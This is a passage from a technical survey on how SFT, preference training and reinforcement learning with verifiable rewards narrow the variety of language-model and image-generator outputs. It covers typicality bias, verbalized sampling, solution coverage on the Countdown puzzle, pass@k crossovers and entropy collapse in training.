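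Raising the coefficient of the KL penalty should hold the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, but it further reduced the variety of summaries per post and also lowered quality. The formula for the optimal policy gives no reason to expect this, though it may have happened because these runs ended far from their optimum. The comparison is also limited because early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, did not work well on long answers.

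The 2024 workshop paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, two quantities that were mixed up in the argument over text-davinci-003. In a controlled series of models, SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so a single "diversity" score for a training stage can mislead.

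*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured variety in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family with a public copy from each training stage. Each copy continued poems, and variety was scored from the average similarity of the continuations' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%. SFT removed the most variety, as it did in Olmo 3, and preference training then roughly halved what remained.

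SFT does not always cause this loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised training can leave a model either narrower or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data set. Imitation roughly reproduces the spread of its examples, so when the result is narrow, the examples were often narrow too. Preference training has no target spread to reproduce, so the second halving needs another explanation.

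### Raters who prefer the familiar

When two answers earn exactly the same reward, the KL-regularised optimum keeps them in the reference model's proportions. Zhang and colleagues argue that in chat the rewards are rarely equal, because people prefer text that feels familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily processed statements more believable. Zhang and colleagues call the result typicality bias and use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is. The reward becomes

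r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β). The bias contributes exp(α · log π_ref / β) to that factor, which is simply π_ref raised to the power α/β. Altogether,

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

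Suppose the reference model produces one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time, and α/β is 5. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, which is a split of 92% to 8%. With α/β at 10, the split is 99% to 1%. So the KL coefficient now affects the split even between equally useful answers, and every reduction in β shifts probability toward the more familiar one.

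Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models. They then fitted the usual preference formula to test whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference data sets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those sets, so the tendency is not limited to people.

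The estimate was fitted using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.05, putting 0.57 directly into the formula gives an exponent of about 12 and turns the 60/40 split into 99/1. But for a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.003 on the total, which gives an exponent of about 1.06 and a split of 61/39.

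The bias can still have a large effect in another way. In the HelpSteer fit, one standard deviation of typicality added about 0.35 points of reward, and at β = 0.05 a reward gap of that size multiplies the odds of the more typical kind of answer over the other by roughly 1,100. The size of the effect depends on how much more typical, per word, one kind of answer is than the other. The data give good evidence that the bias exists but do not support 1 + α/β as a measure of its strength.

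Some of the fitted bias may also reflect differences in quality. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may well give clear prose a higher probability. Controlling for correctness does not remove that difference. Collecting more ratings would not help either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that effects of this kind persist as preference data grow, because even a perfectly estimated reward contains the raters' shared taste.

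### Image generators

Developers tune image generators in the same way, with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pictures. Many generators begin with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, so new noise should give a new picture. A collapsed generator turns different noise into much the same image, perhaps with the same face and golden light each time. Viewers recognise some generators by their look, whatever the subject.

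The formula for the optimum applies to images as well as text, so a shared preference for glossy pictures would concentrate a generator's output just as a preference for familiar phrases concentrates a chatbot's. GRPO can amplify a slight preference. Suppose 12 of 16 pictures in a group are glossy and score 0.01 higher than the other four, and the scores don't otherwise differ. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so each glossy picture gets an advantage of +0.58 and each plain one −1.73. A gap of one point would produce the same advantages. In practice, other differences between the pictures dilute the effect, but it grows as the pictures become more similar in quality in other respects.

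As a remedy, a program can compare the pictures within a group and give a small bonus to those unlike the rest. When the other rewards are equal, the same division by the standard deviation turns that bonus into a full-sized advantage for the four unusual pictures. But the bonus depends on what the program counts as different. If it compares only subjects, a generator can earn the bonus by producing sixteen different animals in the same golden light.

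### The same answer from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different companies often give similar answers, which limits the variety a user can get by asking several models. They put 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models and drew 50 responses to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's own responses exceeded 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began descriptions of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

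Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarity scores have no proper baseline. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but they are a poor comparison because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling rule meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but a large part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

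Jiang and colleagues had described two visible clusters of time metaphors, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant answer with many rare alternatives. Of the responses from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and 3% used anything to do with weaving. In a new sample from 15 newer models, 81% used the river. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a poor example of how models behave in general.

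Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People might also favour the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

Reward training only partly explains why different companies' models give the same answer. Suppose one reference model chooses the river over the thief 60% of the time and another does so 55% of the time. Their answers match 51% of the time. If typicality bias raises both distributions to the sixth power, the river's shares rise to 92% and 77%, and the answers match 73% of the time. But if the second model had chosen the river only 45% of the time, the same sharpening would have reduced matches from 49% to 27%. Reward training can amplify a preference that models already share, but the shared preference has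 to come from somewhere else, such as similar pretraining text, examples generated by the same few models, or raters with the same tastes.

Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but list pretraining data, alignment and contamination by synthetic text among the possible ones. Their comparison of finished models can't separate these. A direct test would measure how much base models agree with each other, and then how much the chat models built from them do.

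Their study does compare reward models with human raters, using 31,250 judgments, with 25 people assessing each item. Raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better, and reward models tracked the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality. When a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training encourages the policy to drop the other. Some of the decline is a statistical effect, though, because any imperfect score correlates less well with human ratings once the clearly good and clearly bad answers are removed.

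### Getting variety back by asking for it

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, which they call verbalized sampling. Their prompt asks the model for five responses, each with a probability, instead of a single response. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most likely reply to any prompt, and that the most likely reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a list of different jokes rather than the one it would usually give. They prove that this could recover the reference model's distribution exactly, provided that the model writes down accurate probabilities.

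In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request. In the preference-trained version of Tulu 3, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, while an ordinary request kept less than a quarter. Much of the variety that training seems to remove is therefore still in the model, as results from the Python prompt had already suggested in 2022.

Zhang and colleagues had people rate how much the two outputs in each pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

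| Task | One response requested | Five requested | Five requested with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for several at once, but for poems and stories, asking for probabilities seems to have helped too. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit on simple questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers had covered 92.8% of the valid ones, compared with 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. With Llama 8B, asking for probabilities did slightly better, covering 93.8% compared with 92.4%. A developer who only needs a long list of valid answers can probably leave the probabilities out.

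The method also uses more tokens per request, and smaller models lose some quality when they have to produce several answers in a fixed format. The extra variety can outweigh these drawbacks when the outputs become training data. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompting method and fine-tuned small models on them. Average accuracy was 30.6% after fine-tuning on problems requested one at a time, below the 32.8% baseline. It reached 36.1% with verbalized sampling and 37.5% with a version spread over several turns.

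Rewording a request also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, including one that casts the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% of the answers that a labelling model could classify to about 35%, while the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that rewording produced many new ideas.

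### Training for variety

Prompting does not change a model's default answer, and most people use the default. Jiang and colleagues therefore want developers to preserve variety during training as well. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data for alignment, describes several methods that differ mainly in which part of training they change. Spectrum Tuning trains on examples with varied valid outputs. DivPO selects responses so as to keep rare but good ones. A method by Chung and colleagues gives unusual responses more weight in the training objective. CRPO broadens the preference criteria to reward novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

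The simplest novelty reward is −ν · log π_ref, which gives higher scores to text that is less likely under the reference model, with ν setting the weight. Adding it changes the exponent on π_ref in the typicality-bias formula to 1 + (α − ν)/β. If ν equals α, the novelty reward cancels the bias and the policy returns to the reference model's proportions. If ν equals α + β, the exponent is zero and all equally useful answers become equally likely. When α is zero, this second condition becomes ν = β, which gives the bonus that MARA adds to answers above its quality threshold.

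The threshold matters because most unlikely text is bad. A reward for novelty alone would give random characters a high score, and a usefulness score that is slightly too high for strange text would let some of them pass the threshold. DivPO's quality requirement guards against the same problem. Both approaches depend on a scorer that rates good answers highly even when they are unusual, and the HelpSteer data suggest that scorers fitted to people's preferences are least reliable on such answers.

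### When narrowing is what people want

For many requests, users are better off with a model whose answers vary little. If a statement has an 80% chance of being true, a useful assistant gives the answer "probably" every time. A model that sampled answers in proportion to their probability would answer "yes" to about 80% of users and "no" to the rest. Developers often lowered the temperature of base models for this reason, though this made the text repetitive. A fine-tuned model can give its best answer without a lowered temperature.

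Preference training also has benefits. In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, the RLHF models did better than the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their advantage was largest on instructions with several steps, which differed most from the training data. Kirk and colleagues suggest RLHF for chatbots that face unpredictable requests, and SFT for tasks that need many different outputs, such as writing stories or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.

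One model now serves both purposes, but a reward that scores one answer at a time can't distinguish between them. A rater who sees 97 offered as a random number has no reason to mark it down, since 97 is as good as any other.

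## A number puzzle in which every lost solution can be counted

Researchers who study chat models have to estimate variety from samples and similarity scores, because nobody can list every good joke or every apt metaphor for time. With Countdown, a number puzzle, they can count every solution. The player gets three or four numbers and must reach a target by using each number exactly once with the four arithmetic operations and brackets. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of operators and five ways to place the brackets, which gives 7,680 expressions, few enough for a program to check them all.

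Zhou and Li (2026) used such a program in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* to measure how many solutions a model loses during reward training. Their main measure is solution coverage, the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that the model produces in a fixed number of samples, usually 320. The program counts 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 as the same step.

They also divide each solution into two parts. The entrance is the first number and operator, such as "4 ×", which both solutions above share. The average test puzzle has about 2.5 entrances that can lead to the target. For any entrance b,

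P(solve through b) = P(choose b) × P(finish correctly, given b)

Zhou and Li call the first factor access and the second execution. If a solution disappears because of access, the model can still do the arithmetic, so a push towards the right opening is enough to recover it, but a push will not help if execution has failed.

### Wider, then narrower

In the main experiment, they used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with three billion parameters, and tested it on 150 puzzles not used in training.

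| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Training first widened the range of solutions the model found and then narrowed it. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers followed the required format, so the early steps probably helped mostly by teaching the format. Zhou and Li therefore measure the decline in coverage from step 50. After that step, coverage fell by two thirds but still ended slightly above the base model's, and pass@256 ended well above the base model's.

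Pass@1 rose about 5.6 times between steps 50 and 275, from 0.051 to 0.285 in the paper's table, although the text gives the rise as more than fiftyfold. Pass@1 had risen about fiftyfold earlier, between the base model and step 50, but coverage was still growing then. After step 150, coverage fell by another quarter and accuracy did not improve.

The policy also lost solutions to puzzles that it could still solve. On the 58 puzzles that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737 while coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. Another 33 puzzles went from solved to unsolved, and none went the other way. The late policy solved none of the 33 even with 2,048 samples per puzzle. However, it never gave a readable answer to any of them in the main test, so formatting problems may explain part of this loss.

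The same trade-off appears in public checkpoints from a second run, in which another developer trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429, while pass@256 fell from 0.750 to 0.621 and coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The share of workable entrances that the model used fell from 93% to 57%.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

To locate the loss, Zhou and Li computed the probability of each of 1,530 correct continuations written by their program at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. Before the first operator, the average log-probability fell by 4.50 per token, making a token about 90 times less likely. After the first operator it fell by only 0.28, a sixteenth as much. In the GRPO run the falls were 8.08 and 0.71, a ratio of 11. These per-token figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the text before the operator is much shorter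 than the text after it. Over whole solutions in the PPO run, log-probability fell by 8.5 before the operator and 3.1 after it, so the text before the operator accounts for about three quarters of the total fall.

They then wrote the entrance into the model's answer, for example "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. This raised the rate at which the step-275 policy solved a puzzle through the chosen entrance from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some increase was inevitable because the policy no longer had to choose the entrance itself, but two comparisons suggest that it retained real skill. With the entrance fixed, only 7% of the possible calculations reach the target, and the step-50 policy reached it 11.3% of the time. The later policy was therefore better at completing these solutions, even though it had almost stopped starting them on its own. In the GRPO run, supplying the entrance raised the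 rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

Some entrances were much easier to recover than others. The step-50 policy had chosen 28 entrances at least 5% of the time, and the step-275 policy chose none of these in 320 samples. When Zhou and Li supplied them, the step-275 policy succeeded 53% of the time, about as often as the step-50 policy. In a wider set of 276 entrances that the step-275 policy never chose, it succeeded 8.7% of the time.

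The drift described earlier, in which common correct answers gain on rare ones, also applies to entrances, so a rare entrance gets only a weak push even if it works well. The PPO run made this worse by drawing only one rollout per prompt, and it had no KL penalty. Over the run's 15 passes through the training puzzles, an entrance that the policy chose 2% of the time and completed 20% of the time would have had about a 6% chance of earning any reward on a given puzzle. Arithmetic practised after one entrance probably carries over to others, which would explain why execution improved even for entrances the policy had stopped choosing.

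### Bringing the lost openings back

Zhou and Li tested several remedies on 100 of the puzzles, with 64 samples for each.

| Change to the step-275 policy | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different valid method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Force a different first operator | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Mix in step-50 predictions for the final answer only | 0.269 | 0.105 |
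| Mix in step-50 predictions during the reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Average layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Draw half the samples from the step-50 policy | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Averaging the weights, known as checkpoint interpolation, worked best for a single model. It sets every parameter in the chosen layers to the midpoint between its early and late values. Coverage rose by 37% and accuracy did not fall. Drawing half the samples from the early policy nearly doubled coverage but lowered accuracy a lot. Both remedies work only if the developer kept an early checkpoint.

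Temperature helped more in a separate sweep than in the table. A temperature of 2.0 raised coverage to 0.194 when combined with min-p, a filter that drops tokens far less likely than the top one. The filter removes most of the nonsense that high temperatures produce. Accuracy fell to 0.238, and coverage was still far below the 0.337 at step 50.

Zhou and Li conclude that a remedy has to act on the opening decisions, but the evidence for this is mixed. They class the request for a different method as a failure and mixing during the reasoning as a success, yet the two raised coverage by almost the same amount. Interpolation changes how the model computes every token, including those after the opening. In the GRPO run, mixing in early predictions for the final answer alone slightly increased the range of first operations, although it should not have helped. A more direct test supports their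 conclusion. With the same token budget, spreading attempts evenly over the workable entrances raised coverage by 7.7 points at step 275 but made no difference at step 50, when the policy still varied its openings. This method needs a program that knows which entrances work.

### From puzzles to ordinary mathematics

No program can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so for larger models Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in each answer. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with SimpleRL, public versions trained directly from them with GRPO. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 0.379 to 0.510, while its pass@64 rose only from 0.754 to 0.760. First-calculation entropy fell by 30% for that model and by 41% for the 14-billion-parameter model. In one school problem about cookies, 10 of the base model's 59 correct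 answers worked backwards from the final count, but none of SimpleRL's 64 answers did.

When given first calculations that it had not used in 64 attempts, the trained 7-billion-parameter model still reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on the harder MATH500. In further Countdown tests, though, the late policy's advantage over the early one shrank when more of the calculation was left to do, so execution may matter more in long solutions.

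Other training recipes kept more variety. In the Olmo 3 series, first-calculation entropy fell only from 1.19 after SFT to 1.14 after RLVR, while pass@1 rose from 0.447 to 0.613. On Countdown, SFT on four solutions per puzzle gave higher coverage than the late GRPO policy (0.709 against 0.268) but lower pass@1 (0.333 against 0.429). This comparison favours SFT, because the program had chosen example solutions with varied openings. When Zhou and Li continued training that SFT model with GRPO, its entropy fell to 0.085, so the variety gained from SFT may not last unless something maintains entropy during later training.

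### When the base model overtakes

Losing one of several solutions matters less if the model can still solve the problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RLVR also makes models lose the ability to solve some problems. They compared trained models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

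Such a crossover can occur even when training helps on average. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model does far better on average. With 256 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the first problem, but training cuts the chance of solving the second from 92% to 2.5%.

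Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap between them either. But distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

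One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as a success only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct, and they use another language model to check the reasoning. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

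They also explain how rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the policy's reasoning is correct, then in a large GRPO group the average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Correct reasoning therefore becomes more common. But the calculation treats correct reasoning as a single category, and a rare correct method within it can still disappear.

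Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The sample was small and the problems fairly easy, but the crossover also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely.

Another reply is that most training runs are too short to discover anything. ProRL, a recipe from NVIDIA, trains for much longer on varied tasks, uses a KL penalty, and periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent policy. Its developers reported that it extends what a small model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions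 that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve.

The results varied widely between tasks. On one graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, which is evidence that training really extended what the model could solve. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% against the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024. Of the 48 newly solved questions, only nine were in mathematics.

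### How solid the crossover is

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) found that much of the published evidence for crossovers is weaker than it looks on the graphs. Estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so the usual separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind at a larger one. At the usual token limits, only one of nine public models passed, and it no longer passed after a correction for multiple tests. But some of these tests had little power to detect a small loss, so failing them is weak evidence that no crossover exists.

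Token limits can also create or hide a crossover. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong. For one trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, Yang found no crossover at a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported crossover at 32,000. On 1,060 competition problems with the longer limit, that model and ProRL beat their shared starting model by 8 and 11 points with one attempt per problem, but trailed it by about two points with 128 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss.

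The two-point deficit came from a small group of problems. Each of the smaller models lost 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once and gained about a dozen that it had not. Difficulty alone did not determine which problems were lost. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. On lost problems, the trained models usually repeated a wrong answer, and in about half the cases it was the answer the starting model had given most often.

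A correct opening did not reliably lead to correct answers on these problems, which limits how far the Countdown result extends. Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to nine lost problems. With the first 128 tokens, it failed in all 288 attempts. With 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution in some cases, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time. A Countdown solution has at most about ten tokens left after the entrance, while a long solution leaves the model many later chances to return to its usual wrong answer. In some cases it did so after working out the correct step.

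Yang also trained models from a single starting point and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, though by only 10 to 17 problems at 4,096. The SFT model, which had learned from reference solutions, finished 24 problems ahead of the base model. The GRPO models had learned only from their own answers and a score.

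The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 pairs of base and finished models on tasks that require several rounds of tool use. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts on 12% of tasks, and the finished version did so on 44%. The finished version succeeded every time on 26% of tasks, while the base version did not do so on any. The finished models had gone through their developers' whole training process, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. The base models also had a more forgiving interface for calling tools, although the finished models did worse when given the same interface.

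### Whether RLVR adds abilities

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Updates on easier problems could lower pass@256, but restricting updates to the problems with the lowest success rates raised it above the base model's level.

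The loss is not inevitable in theory either. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that a crossover occurs, but the proof assumes that every strategy for the hardest problems loses probability. A crossover appeared in all 400 simulated cases that met this condition, and in none where the hardest problems kept a well-rewarded backup strategy.

Much of what short training adds seems to have been in the base model already. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The same study found a modest but real gain in reasoning after longer training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can learn behaviour almost absent from its base model if the reward is accurate and frequent enough to guide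 it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a model got help from a teacher model on problems near the limit of its ability and was then trained with reinforcement learning, which raised both pass@1 and pass@256. The model's new methods came from the teacher, which fits the earlier result on distillation.

The claim that RLVR never adds abilities is therefore too strong, although the open models tested, most of which have fewer than 40 billion parameters, commonly lose the ability to solve problems they rarely solved before. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model's chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of its chances of getting each step right. At 90% per step, a model completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%,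 it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training that only made familiar steps more reliable would have turned a problem the model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts into one it solves routinely.

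## Entropy collapse in training runs for mathematical reasoning

A policy's entropy falls as it settles on fewer openings and methods, so developers can track this narrowing in the training log without counting solutions. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy in 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics or programming problems with GRPO and three related algorithms, without a KL penalty.

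In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average across 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so both measures changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

A simple curve fitted the relationship closely:

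R = −a · e^H + b

In the equation R = −a·exp(H) + b, R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy of the next-token choice in natural-log units, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 34% when H is 0.6, 48% when H is 0.1 and 50% when H is zero. Entropy can't fall below zero, so accuracy in this run can't exceed b − a, or 50%. Learning stops at that point because all the answers in a group are identical and earn identical rewards, which leaves GRPO with no training signal.

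Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of their Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The predictions were typically off by 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Training Qwen2.5-7B with three algorithms produced the same curve, and the constants changed smoothly with model size. They warn that the relationship may not be universal, since researchers had seen different patterns with other models, or when training on answers that the policy had not sampled.

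### Is accuracy bought with entropy?

Cui and colleagues describe the policy as trading entropy for reward. The curve alone can't establish this, because learning to avoid mistakes lowers entropy too. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (a different team from the one that developed ARMOR), split the entropy of whole responses into three parts:

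H = h(ρ) + ρ · H₊ + (1 − ρ) · H₋

Here ρ is the share of correct answers, H₊ and H₋ are the entropies among correct and wrong answers, and h(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, which is at most about 0.69. In the experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If H₊ is 50 and H₋ is 200, raising accuracy from 30% to 60% lowers total entropy from about 156 to 111, even if the relative frequencies of the correct methods don't change.

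Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient to test whether accuracy still rises when entropy is kept from falling. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the alternatives. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, had more success with an entropy bonus that adapts during training. The bonus applies only while entropy is below a threshold, which they set at the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Its coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each step below the threshold and shrinks by the same amount at each step above it. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold, while accuracy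 on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and surpassed that of a run without the bonus.

If H returns to its starting value, the curve predicts no gain in accuracy. The curve and its ceiling therefore apply to runs where nothing keeps entropy from falling, not to what reinforcement learning can achieve in general. Cui and colleagues themselves attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy.

### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

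The cause of the fall can be worked out for a single next-token choice. Let z_i be the logit of token i and p_i its probability. If training changes the logits by small amounts Δz_i, the probabilities change by

Δp_i ≈ p_i · (Δz_i − average Δz)

where the average weights each token by its probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. Entropy is the sum of −p_i · log p_i, and the changes in probability add up to zero, so the change in entropy is

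ΔH ≈ −Σ Δp_i · log p_i = −Cov(log p, Δz)

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is positive when the logits that rise the most belong to tokens that were already likely, and in that case entropy falls. The expected policy gradient changes each logit by the learning rate η times the token's probability times its advantage A, which gives

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p · A)

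If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the likely token leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, their advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. Multiplying by the probabilities gives logit changes of +0.09η and −0.09η, so the gap between the tokens widens and entropy falls. If the unlikely token earns the reward instead, the signs reverse and entropy rises by the same amount.

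Reward training could raise entropy, but it usually doesn't because a pretrained model tends to be right when it is confident. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between the probability of a whole answer and its advantage while training Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance was large early on, when entropy fell fastest, and later shrank but stayed positive. It was also higher on easy problems than on hard ones, where the model's confidence was a poorer guide to correctness.

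In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) later found support for the formula at the token level by comparing successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

### Noise that lowers entropy by itself

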